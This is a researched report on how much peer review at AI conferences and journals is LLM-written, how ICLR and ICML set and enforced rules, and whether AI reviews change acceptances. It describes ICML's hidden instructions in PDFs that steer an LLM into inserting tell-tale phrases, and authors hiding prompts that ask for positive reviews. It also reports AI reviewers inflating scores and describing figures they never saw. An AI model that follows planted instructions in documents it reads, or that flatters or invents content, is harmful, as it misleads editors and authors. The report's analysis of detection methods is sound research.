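In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews he received from ICLR 2026. He offered a bounty on social media for an analysis of the conference's submissions and reviews. Pangram, the detector company, took up the offer. ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so the company could download all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*.

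Emi reported for Pangram that EditLens, the company's model for grading AI editing, classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. The model detected AI involvement, ranging from light editing to full generation, in more than half of the reviews.

The papers contained much less AI text. Pangram rated 61% of them as mostly human-written and 9% as more than half AI text. Several hundred papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and ICLR had removed some others before the scan. Plagiarism Today suggests that workload explains the difference, because reviewers had two weeks to review five papers each, while authors were writing up work they had chosen to do.

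Detector errors on reviews written without an LLM almost certainly don't explain the 21%, since EditLens labelled none of ICLR's 2022 reviews fully AI-generated. But those old reviews include none that a person wrote and an LLM polished. Saha and colleagues found that an earlier Pangram model had a 3% error rate on carefully polished reviews. If EditLens has the same rate, then even if reviewers had polished every review that wasn't LLM-written, about 1,900 of the 15,899 flags would be wrong, and the true share would be about 18%. The correction could be larger if reviewers used careless prompts, although the LLM may then have added criticisms that the reviewer hadn't made.

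A bigger problem is that the label "fully AI-generated" probably also covers most reviews in which an LLM expanded a person's main points, as it did in Saha and colleagues' test. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a person's judgement in an LLM's words, as may some of the reviews counted in the earlier estimates.

Pangram also has a commercial interest in a high number because it sells detection software, and Emi's post ends by calling on conferences and publishers to use AI detection. To its credit, the company published the results for the whole conference on a public website, where anyone can compare them with the reviews. ICLR ran two detectors of its own on every review to alert area chairs, but its account of the process doesn't include a share to compare with Pangram's.

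### Higher scores and longer reviews

The average score was about 4.4 out of 10 in fully AI-generated reviews and about 4.1 in fully human ones. The AI-generated reviews were also considerably longer, while AI-edited reviews were about as long as human ones. Papers with more AI text received lower scores.

Emi concludes from the first difference that LLMs were judging the papers. If reviewers had only used LLMs to write up their own opinions, he argues, the two averages should be the same. He suspects that the scores are higher because LLMs tend to flatter people.

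This assumes that the reviewers who used LLMs would otherwise have given the same scores as everyone else, which may well be false. Liang and colleagues found more LLM text in reviews from people who had low confidence or were close to the deadline, and a reviewer who is unsure or in a hurry may be more generous even without an LLM. The two groups may also have reviewed different papers. Comparing reviews of the same paper would rule out differences between papers, but someone would have to assign LLM use at random to rule out differences between reviewers and show whether LLM use caused the 0.3-point gap.

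Other evidence on scores is mixed. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, Latona and colleagues also found higher scores in LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024. But *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's commentary on the Pangram scan, notes that earlier community analyses had suggested that AI-generated reviews were harsher. It also describes a paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classed as 100% AI-generated. Such cases are compatible with a small difference in average scores.

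### Change over time

Shen and Wang applied the same detector to samples of about 500 papers a year, so their figures show a trend better than a series of scans with different software would. They classed 7.3% of ICLR reviews as AI-generated in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. They classed none as AI-generated in 2023, which is a second check on the detector because ICLR released that year's reviews a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

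Shen and Wang's figure of 20.0% for ICLR 2025 is close to Pangram's 21% for ICLR 2026, but their detectors are too different for this to show that growth had nearly stopped. Shen and Wang's detector was trained on imitation reviews from a single LLM, so it may have missed many reviews by other LLMs. If it did, the true share in 2025 was higher than 20%, and it could have risen or fallen afterwards.

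Three groups have measured LLM use in ICLR 2024 reviews. Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had substantially changed 10.6% of sentences, Shen and Wang classified 7.3% of reviews as AI-generated, and Latona and colleagues found that at least 15.8% of reviews were LLM-assisted. All three could be right, since LLMs should have helped with more reviews than they wrote almost completely.

The newest conference figures come from ICML 2026, where reviewers worked early in the year. Some were banned from using LLMs, while others worked under a permissive policy that allowed polishing. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on 800 reviews and weighted the results to represent the whole main track. Pangram classed 52% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. Weighted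 by the number of papers under each policy, these figures suggest that about 57% of main-track reviews contained AI text. This is similar to the "over half" that Pangram found at ICLR a few months earlier, although the two results come from different samples, rules and sets of labels.

ICML's hidden-instruction check flagged far fewer reviews, about 1.5% under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive policy. Because the instructions are in the conference's PDF, the check misses reviewers who give the LLM only their own draft to polish. It also misses reviewers who rewrite the LLM's answer.

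### Journals

The share of journal reviews flagged as AI-written has also risen, but the rise began later. At *Nature Communications*, Shen and Wang's detector flagged none of 348 reviews from 2022, 1 of 287 from 2023, 8 of 460 from 2024 and 50 of 406 (12.3%) from 2025. The 2025 figure has a sampling margin of error of about three percentage points. The sharpest quarterly rise came at the end of 2024. These results are consistent with the estimates for Nature Portfolio journals, which showed no rise but covered only about the first year after ChatGPT's release.

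The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used Pangram's detector to scan submissions and reviewers' reports from ten of its journals between 2021 and 2024, as Evanko and Di Natale describe in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*. The scan covered 29,544 peer-review comments, according to Slashdot. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that 5% of the 2024 reviews probably contained LLM text, compared with 23% of the abstracts in submitted manuscripts. At ICLR 2026, there was more AI text in reviews than in papers. But abstracts are a small part of a paper, and probably the part that authors polish most, so the contrast may be weak evidence about whole papers.

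An AACR scan for 2025 would be more useful now. If AACR's journals changed as *Nature Communications* did, the 5% figure is badly out of date.

### What reviewers admit

Surveys of reviewers can reveal uses of AI that leave no trace in the text of a review, such as having an LLM summarise the paper. In 2025 the publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers, and *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. The share ranged from 31% in North America to 77% in China, with 46% in Europe and 65% in Africa, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). It was 61% among early-career researchers. Some of the regional difference may come from reviewers using AI to help with their English, but the published summaries do not separate this from other uses.

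A 2025 survey by IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, found a lower figure, with 32% of respondents saying they had used generative AI when reviewing. A survey by another publisher, Wiley, found 12% in 2024. The publishers asked different people different questions, so the numbers do not show a trend.

UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* reports that the most common use among IOP's respondents was editing for grammar and flow. In the results IOP Publishing released, only 6% said they had uploaded a full article and asked for a review. That percentage seems to refer to reviewers who use AI, which would make it about 2% of all respondents. The figure is probably too low, since reviewers have the most reason to hide this use.

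Reviewers report less AI use to journals than in anonymous surveys. The JAMA Network's medical journals have asked reviewers about AI use since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues. The reply in *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* reports that authors declared AI use in up to 6% of submissions, and reviewers declared it less often. Even anonymous surveys may undercount AI use. At ICML 2026, 22.5% of survey respondents under the LLM ban admitted using one, while Pangram classed almost half of the sampled reviews for papers under the ban as AI-generated or mixed.

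### Why the numbers differ

| Venue | Date | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS, CoRL and EMNLP | 2023 | Word frequencies (Liang and colleagues) | 9.1%, 6.5% and 16.9% of text |
| ICLR | 2024 | Word frequencies (Liang and colleagues) | 10.6% of text |
| ICLR | 2024 and 2025 | Detector trained on one LLM (Shen and Wang) | 7.3% and 20.0% of reviews AI-generated |
| *Nature Communications* | 2024 and 2025 | Same approach, trained on the journal's reviews (Shen and Wang) | 1.7% and 12.3% of reviews AI-generated |
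| Ten AACR journals | 2024 | Pangram (Evanko and Di Natale) | 5% of reports probably contain AI text |
| ICLR | 2026 | Pangram's EditLens (Emi) | 21% of reviews fully AI-generated, over half with some AI involvement |
| ICML, papers under the LLM ban | 2026 | Pangram on a sample (Kim and colleagues) | 48% of reviews AI-generated or mixed |
| ICML, papers under the permissive policy | 2026 | Pangram on a sample (Kim and colleagues) | 63% of reviews AI-generated or mixed |
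| ICML, reviews under the LLM ban | 2026 | Hidden-instruction check (Kim and colleagues) | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Physical sciences | 2025 | Survey (IOP Publishing) | 32% of respondents have used AI |
| All fields | 2025 | Survey by Frontiers (NISO) | 53% of reviewers use AI |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from counting different things. Suppose 100 reviewers write four reviews each, and half of them have an LLM rewrite half of the text of one review. No review would be fully AI-written, but a survey would find that 50% of reviewers use AI. A perfect detector would find AI text in 50 of the 400 reviews, or 12.5%, and a perfect version of the word-frequency method would give about 6%.

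The methods also miss different uses. If reviewers answered honestly, a survey would count those who restate an LLM's criticisms in their own words, but a detector that scores wording would miss them.

Field and date account for much of the rest. AI researchers took up LLMs early, and their conferences give them several papers to review in a few weeks, so ICLR and ICML reviews probably contain more AI text than reviews in most of science. The journal figures also end earlier than the conference figures. At *Nature Communications* the share rose sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, so any figure from 2024 is a poor guide to the reviews journals receive now.

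## What happened when conferences set rules for AI in reviewing and enforced them?

ICLR and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, set different rules for their 2026 reviewers. ICLR allowed LLM use if reviewers disclosed it, and in practice treated AI-written reviews as possibly low-quality. ICML banned LLMs for most reviewers and allowed the rest limited use. It caught 506 reviewers breaking the ban and rejected 497 papers as a penalty, though many more reviewers probably broke the ban unnoticed. In a randomized experiment at ICML, the choice of rule barely affected which papers the conference accepted.

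### ICLR: allowed if disclosed

In August 2025 ICLR announced that authors and reviewers for its 2026 conference had to disclose any use of an LLM and were responsible for everything they submitted. Both rules came from the conference's code of ethics, so ICLR could reject the papers of anyone who broke them. A reviewer who had an LLM write a whole review could have their own submissions rejected if the review contained falsehoods, or if they breached confidentiality by giving the paper to the LLM. ICLR also warned authors not to hide text in a paper telling an LLM to write a positive review, because it would treat this as attempted collusion.

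Three months later, ICLR threatened to use these powers. Researchers were complaining about AI-written reviews, and Pangram had classed 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated. ICLR said it would desk-reject papers that used LLMs extensively without disclosing it. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could also have their own papers rejected. Detectors would only flag suspicious cases for area chairs to check, and ICLR would reject a paper only if a chair found concrete evidence.

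ICLR treated reviewers more mildly than this suggested. According to its March 2026 account, ICLR emailed area chairs only about reviews that both of its detectors had marked as entirely AI-written, and the chairs were to weigh the flag along with other signs of poor quality. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly mark as low-quality will be removed from the reviewer pool, as in earlier years. ICLR did not want to penalise people who had used an LLM for the writing but made sound judgements. The account mentions no reviewer who had a paper rejected over an AI-written review. Failing to disclose an LLM seems to have carried no penalty if the review was otherwise acceptable.

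ICLR enforced its rules more strictly against authors, because it could prove that a reference was invented. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It wrongly flagged many real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked every paper with flagged references. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. It desk-rejected 779 papers in total, for all reasons, and says invented references partly explain why the rate was higher than in past years.

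A data leak made enforcement harder. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handles ICLR's reviews, and published the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset scores to what they were before the rebuttals and assigned the papers to different area chairs. Chairs who had to catch up on unfamiliar papers probably had little time to deal with suspicious reviews, although ICLR does not give this as a reason for its leniency.

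*AI's latest casualty* argues for disclosure rules like ICLR's, on the grounds that reviewers under a ban will use AI anyway and hide it. ICLR 2026 could have tested this, but its account doesn't include how many reviewers disclosed LLM use. If few did, reviewers often hide their AI use even without a ban.

### ICML: a ban for some, limited use for others

ICML banned LLMs for all reviewers in 2025. Before changing the rule, its program chairs surveyed past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive rule. About 40% said they would find it harder to review, and might decline to, if they couldn't use an LLM for writing. The survey was small (74 of the 500 people asked replied to the version that offered a complete ban), but any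 single rule would clearly have displeased many reviewers, so ICML adopted two.

Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could give the paper to an LLM that met privacy conditions and ask it to explain concepts, search for related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to summarise or judge the paper, or to suggest questions for the authors. ICML suggested that reviewers write their summary, their overall judgement and three main reasons for that judgement without the LLM before using it for polishing.

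Authors could require the ban for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to accept it too. In the main track, authors required it for 29.4% of papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and the rest accepted either, according to Kim and colleagues. ICML did not put anyone who preferred the permissive policy under the ban. Except for 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited later, everyone under the ban had chosen it or said either policy was fine.

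Agarwal and colleagues hoped that people who had opted in would be more likely to comply. They also knew that allowing polishing would make the permissive policy harder to enforce, and ICML actively checked compliance only with the ban.

### The hidden-instruction check

The check ran in four steps, as described by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
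2. For each paper they drew two phrases at random. They hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling an LLM to include both phrases in the review.
3. Software searched each submitted review for its paper's two phrases.
4. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

A chance match is very unlikely because a dictionary of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If a reviewer who uses no LLM happens to write ten of the phrases, those ten form 45 pairs, and the chance that the paper's pair is among them is about 1 in 320 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban were like this, the chance of at least one false match would be about 1 in 6,000. The organisers' figure is 1 in 10,000.

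This guarantee is much stronger than a detector's error rate, because it comes from the random draw and doesn't depend on how reviewers write.

The check misses a lot, however. It misses reviewers who give an LLM only their own draft or who reword its answer. Reviewers can also find the hidden text and remove it, which became easier once the method was public, and it was public for almost the whole review period. Some LLMs ignore the instruction, although most models followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests before the submission deadline. Agarwal and colleagues say that the check may catch only the most careless cases, where someone gives the PDF to an LLM and copies out the answer.

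Even so, the check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers bound by the ban. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because the check had flagged more than half of what they wrote. Some of the reviewers caught wrote to the organisers and accepted responsibility.

ICML also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their reciprocal reviewers were among those caught. In their post, the organisers first attributed these papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers. They corrected the number to 398 on 26 March 2026 because the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. At the conference's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, ICML would otherwise have accepted about 130 of the 497 papers.

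The same check flagged about 2.9% of the reviews under the permissive policy, and ICML took no action on them. Those reviewers were allowed to give the PDF to an LLM, so the phrases were weaker evidence of a breach.

### The randomized experiment

ICML used the two policies to run an experiment between January and April 2026. Several of the researchers were also conference organisers, so they were partly evaluating their own rules.

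In one part, they took the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and switched a random 10% to the ban. The switched papers went only to reviewers under the ban. The others could have reviewers under either policy, so the two groups differed less than they would have if those papers had gone only to reviewers under the permissive policy.

| Average for each group of papers | Switched to the ban (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
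| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chair's quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The margin of error on the difference in acceptance is about two percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. Area chairs also rated them slightly higher, but half of that difference disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS found that people rate a review more highly when it is padded without adding useful information.

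In the other part, ICML randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. All of them were willing to review under either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed the permissive one. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each, so differences between papers could not explain the results. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, and reviews under the permissive policy were 199 characters longer. On the 560 papers with ratings for both groups, area chairs saw no difference in quality.

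The ban seems to have changed many reviewers' behavior. Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. This comparison is not purely random, because the first group includes papers whose authors had asked for the ban and reviewers who had chosen it. For the randomized reviewers, the shares were 48.2% and 35.4%, which suggests that the ban itself raised the share of human-written reviews by about 13 percentage points. Some of the AI text that remained under the ban may have come from grammar checkers with LLM features, which reviewers could use inadvertently.

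The experiment measured the effect of assigning a rule, not the effect of AI-written reviews, because some reviewers under each policy used LLMs and many did not. For the papers that ICML randomly switched to the ban, Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews as human-written, about 22 percentage points more than under the permissive policy. If LLM involvement raised a review's score by 0.2 points, the average scores of the two groups would therefore differ by only about 0.04 points, roughly the margin of error. The experiment could well have missed an effect of 0.2 points, though it would almost certainly have detected one of a full point.

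Choosing a ban over the other rule is unlikely to change a conference's acceptance rates or average scores much if reviewers follow it about as well as ICML's did. The choice therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as confidentiality and what authors have agreed to.

### What reviewers admitted afterwards

In July 2026 Kim and colleagues invited ICML's reviewers and chairs to an anonymous survey and received 1,486 valid responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers. Half of the reviewers had used an LLM, including 22.5% of those under the ban. Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% had done at least one thing it explicitly forbade.

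The most common forbidden use under the permissive policy was brainstorming feedback or questions, which 24.2% reported. Another 16.2% had an LLM draft an outline or parts of the review, and 14.8% asked it for the paper's strengths or weaknesses. Many uses were not on the policy's lists. For example, 40.7% had an LLM check the paper's technical correctness, and 22.8% had it expand their notes into full text.

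Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use mostly blamed workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. ICML had planned to give each reviewer five or six papers. One respondent said the LLM may sometimes have led them to change their final judgement, which the permissive policy was meant to prevent. About 10% of reviewers weren't sure which policy they had been under, though the survey came two months after reviewing ended, so some may have forgotten.

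The rules influenced many reviewers. Of those who had not used an LLM and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Some also distrusted LLMs or wanted to form their own opinion.

About 7% of the people invited answered the survey, and they were probably more conscientious than average. ICML gives its best quarter of reviewers a Gold award, and 41% of the responding reviewers had one. Weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the rates of rule-breaking, which became 23.3% and 35.9%. But weighting by award cannot correct for other differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. ICML also excluded from the survey everyone it had caught breaking the rules. The true rates are therefore probably higher, as Pangram's results also suggest.

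The survey gives a rough idea of how much the hidden-instruction check missed. The check caught 506 of the about 11,000 reviewers working under the ban, or between 4% and 5%. If 22.5% of the others also used an LLM, the check caught fewer than one in five of those who broke the ban. The reviewers penalized were those who took the least trouble to hide their LLM use.

Many respondents doubted that any conference could enforce a rule about LLM use. Several praised ICML's check but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models can avoid it. Some wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others wanted to allow nearly all LLM use and penalise only bad reviews, which is close to what ICLR did.

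### Punishing co-authors

When ICML rejected a paper over its reciprocal reviewer's conduct, the penalty also affected the paper's other authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows a broader penalty. If a reviewer breaches the LLM policy, ICML can reject every submission they co-authored, whatever its merit. In practice, ICML seems to have rejected only papers that had named the offender as their reciprocal reviewer.

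The organisers had defended such penalties before reviewing began. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn group leaders that they could lose all their papers over abuse they knew nothing about, and urge them to work closely with their co-authors. That makes sense for offences in a paper, such as hidden prompts or careless AI-generated text, because every author can read the paper before submission. It makes much less sense for reviews, because reviewing is confidential and ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. Co-authors could remind a colleague to follow the rules but could not check whether they had.

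Reciprocity is a better defence of the rejection. Each paper takes up several people's time, and in return its authors nominate one of themselves to review other papers. If the nominee hands the work to an LLM after agreeing not to, the authors have not done their share, whoever is to blame. On this view the rejection resembles the penalty for a reviewer who never delivers, which can also lead to the rejection of papers that person wrote with others. It still seems harsh when the check flagged one review out of five, and a student on the paper may have had no say in the nomination.

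A researcher quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* expected the penalties to demotivate reviewers, who would avoid the ban next time and use LLMs under a looser policy. If he is right, conferences will struggle to find enough reviewers to offer a ban to authors who want one. Marie Soulière of the publisher Frontiers thought the case showed a need for clear guidance on AI use. The survey supports her on the permissive policy, since many reviewers were unsure what it allowed, but there was little to misunderstand about the ban.

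### Secret tests

ICML's check met less resistance than a similar one at NeurIPS, which hid instructions in its papers in mid-2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who thinks a trap damages the trust reviewing depends on by "treating your reviewers as suspects". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected that such tests blame reviewers too much and leave the bigger problems of peer review unsolved.

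Auer's experience shows that the tests can also hurt authors. He sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made the hidden text visible. He assumed that the first paper's authors had added it and recommended rejection, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar text in a second paper. The mistake was easy to make because conferences have told reviewers that hidden prompts are a form of cheating by authors. NeurIPS said that it told reviewers who reported the prompts not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who lowered a score without reporting the prompt would not have received that message.

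NeurIPS declined to discuss the method in detail because doing so would make it less effective. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's check, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated reviews. Shah is not a neutral judge, but the praise in the ICML survey supports his account.

A match may also be less reliable at NeurIPS than at ICML. The Transmitter reports that the NeurIPS phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write, and Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used a few common phrases for every paper, the calculation that protected ICML's reviewers does not apply. A match would then justify a closer look at the review, but would be much too weak to justify rejecting anyone's paper.

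### Current rules at other conferences

Conferences differ in their rules on AI in reviewing. Kim and colleagues found that the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned it completely in 2026, while several human-computer interaction conferences allow it only for help with language.

NeurIPS has different rules for each track. In the main track, NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to share any part of a submission with an LLM it has not approved, though they may use chatbots for background research. It is also testing its own LLM with reviewers who volunteer. For each paper, the experiment randomly assigns them no LLM, an LLM with little guidance or one with structured guidance, and the conference logs every exchange. The evaluations and datasets track bans all LLM use by reviewers, and reviewers of position papers must promise not to write reviews with AI.

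The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) reviews its conference papers through a shared system called ACL Rolling Review. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) encourages reviewers to use generative tools responsibly and transparently. Kim and colleagues say reviewers may use tools that help them check proofs. ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* puts egregious violations of its LLM guidelines in the same category as missing a deadline without warning.

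| Venue | What reviewers may do with an LLM | What organisers can see | Possible penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Background research without sharing the paper, or the conference's own LLM in the experiment | Logs from the conference's own LLM | Rejection of own papers for gross negligence |
| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets track | Nothing | The review | Rejection of own papers for serious violations |
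| ACL Rolling Review | Limited help, such as checking proofs | The review | Treatment as an irresponsible reviewer for egregious violations |
| Next ICLR | Limited help with writing | The original assessment and the exchanges with the LLM | Rejection of all own papers, limits on future submissions |

The next ICLR will require much more evidence than the last one. Reviewers must submit their original assessment and everything they typed into the LLM. ICLR will treat a substantial mismatch between the assessment and the final review as misrepresentation, even if the review is good. Authors will not see the original assessment, but senior chairs may.

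This deals with the main difficulty of a rule that allows polishing, because a chair with both versions can check whether the LLM added a criticism. It does little against a reviewer who has an LLM write the "original" assessment too. ICLR forbids this and may run detectors on reviews, but rough LLM-written notes, reworded by hand, would be hard to distinguish from a person's own.

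## Does AI-written reviewing change which papers are accepted?

AI-written reviewing probably changes which papers are accepted, but so far it has affected few of them. At ICLR 2024, papers with one AI-assisted review were about three percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one, although this estimate is uncertain and may be too high. There is stronger evidence that AI reviews of the same paper tend to make the same points, which leaves an area chair with fewer independent opinions than reviews.

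### The ICLR 2024 study

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, analysed all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They counted a review as AI-assisted if the detector GPTZero gave it less than a 50% probability of being human-written, so the term covers reviews polished with AI as well as fully AI-written ones. Nearly half of the papers had at least one AI-assisted review.

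They first took 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted and two human reviews, and compared the AI-assisted score with one human score, using another human score as a rough guide to the paper's quality. The AI-assisted scores were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. The gap was 0.45 points for papers where the score used as a guide was the lowest possible.

Acceptance needs a different comparison, because each paper gets only one decision. Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers in three steps:

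1. Take each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review.
2. Find papers with the same number of reviews, all human, in which all but one of the scores equal the first paper's human scores.
3. Of these, choose the one whose abstract and reviews are most similar to the first paper's.

For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could match one with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. The third scores can differ because a higher score is one way an AI-assisted review could help a paper.

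Matching worked for 2,580 of 2,619 papers. Those with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than their matches. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the rate was 4.9 points above the 73.6% acceptance rate of papers with only human reviews. If AI-assisted reviews caused the whole 3.1-point difference, about 80 papers were accepted because of one.

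### How much of the difference is real?

The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 points for the overall effect. The change in scores suggests that the effect is in the lower half of that range. An extra 0.14 points in one of four reviews raises a paper's average by less than 0.04. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimated how strongly average scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2024 and 2025. By their estimate, that increase would raise a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 73.6% to about 76%, which is about half of the 4.9 points. The rest may be chance, or a long and fluent review may persuade an area chair more than its score does.

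The matching also doesn't control for differences between reviewers, such as how hurried or unsure they were. The public scores are the final ones, given after rebuttals, so a paper's reviewers may already have influenced each other.

Detector errors probably work in the other direction. GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, and at that rate nearly a tenth of the reviews it flagged in 2024 were written by humans. It also missed some AI-assisted reviews, which were then counted as human-written. Both errors make the two groups more alike and the measured difference smaller.

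The result also describes the reviewers and LLMs of one conference more than two years ago. At ICML 2026, acceptance rates were nearly the same under the ban and the permissive policy, but Kim and colleagues were testing the effect of the policies, not of the AI-assisted reviews themselves.

Pangram's figures suggest that the permissive policy added about 0.8 reviews with AI text per paper. If each of these reviews had raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, the policy would have raised it by roughly 2.5 points, more than ICML's margin of error allows. The experiment could not have detected an effect of one point per review. Both results can therefore be correct if the effect was near the low end of the 2024 range, or if it has shrunk since.

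### Weak papers and area chairs

LLM-assisted reviewers seem to be most generous to papers that are unlikely to be accepted anyway. Sharma and colleagues compared LLM-assisted and other reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025. When a separate human reviewer had given a paper 3 or less, the LLM-assisted scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher. For medium and good papers, the gap was close to zero. An extra half point in one review rarely gets a paper accepted when the other reviewers want to reject it, which may be another reason acceptance rates change so little.

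Area chairs, who write metareviews summarizing the reviews and recommending a decision, also use LLMs. Their recommendations affect decisions more directly than reviews do. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial LLM use in up to 49% of metareviews at ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same average score and level of disagreement among reviewers, those with LLM-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance.

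The chairs were probably not just copying an LLM's verdict. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write metareviews for 230 papers, it recommended accepting 19% of them, while ICLR had accepted 47%. Chairs may find it easier to leave the writing to an LLM when they accept a paper, since authors then demand fewer explanations.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

AI reviews could also improve decisions if they find errors that people miss. The number they find depends heavily on the system. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. In some papers, for example, the abstract claimed a larger speed-up than the results showed. Two open-weight LLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. In ordinary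 reviews, they missed every reversed trend. When they received only a paper's text, half of their reviews described figures the models had not seen.

The AI reviewers' scores were almost useless for telling strong papers from weak ones. They averaged between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, while human scores averaged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. Reassuringly, giving the authors a prestigious or an obscure affiliation made no difference to the AI reviewers' scores or to the errors they found.

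Both models were old by the time of the audit, and newer systems do better. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a paper in five stages, using tools to run code and search the web, and then criticises its own draft. It found 64% of 783 inserted errors, compared with 43% for the same kind of LLM with a single prompt. These errors differed from Alharbi's, so the two studies' percentages are only loosely comparable. Human reviewers set a low standard for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

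Scoring has improved less clearly. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three recent LLMs with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. For rejected papers, the OpenAI and Claude models' scores were similar to the human ones, while Gemini's were higher. All three models used a narrower range of scores than the human reviewers, and none separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters.

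The most favourable evidence comes from outside AI research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points did not appear in the human reviews.

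The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers, because they could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine, presumably including minor ones. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer. They often didn't know the conventions of a subfield, lost track of material in long papers, or treated small issues as serious.

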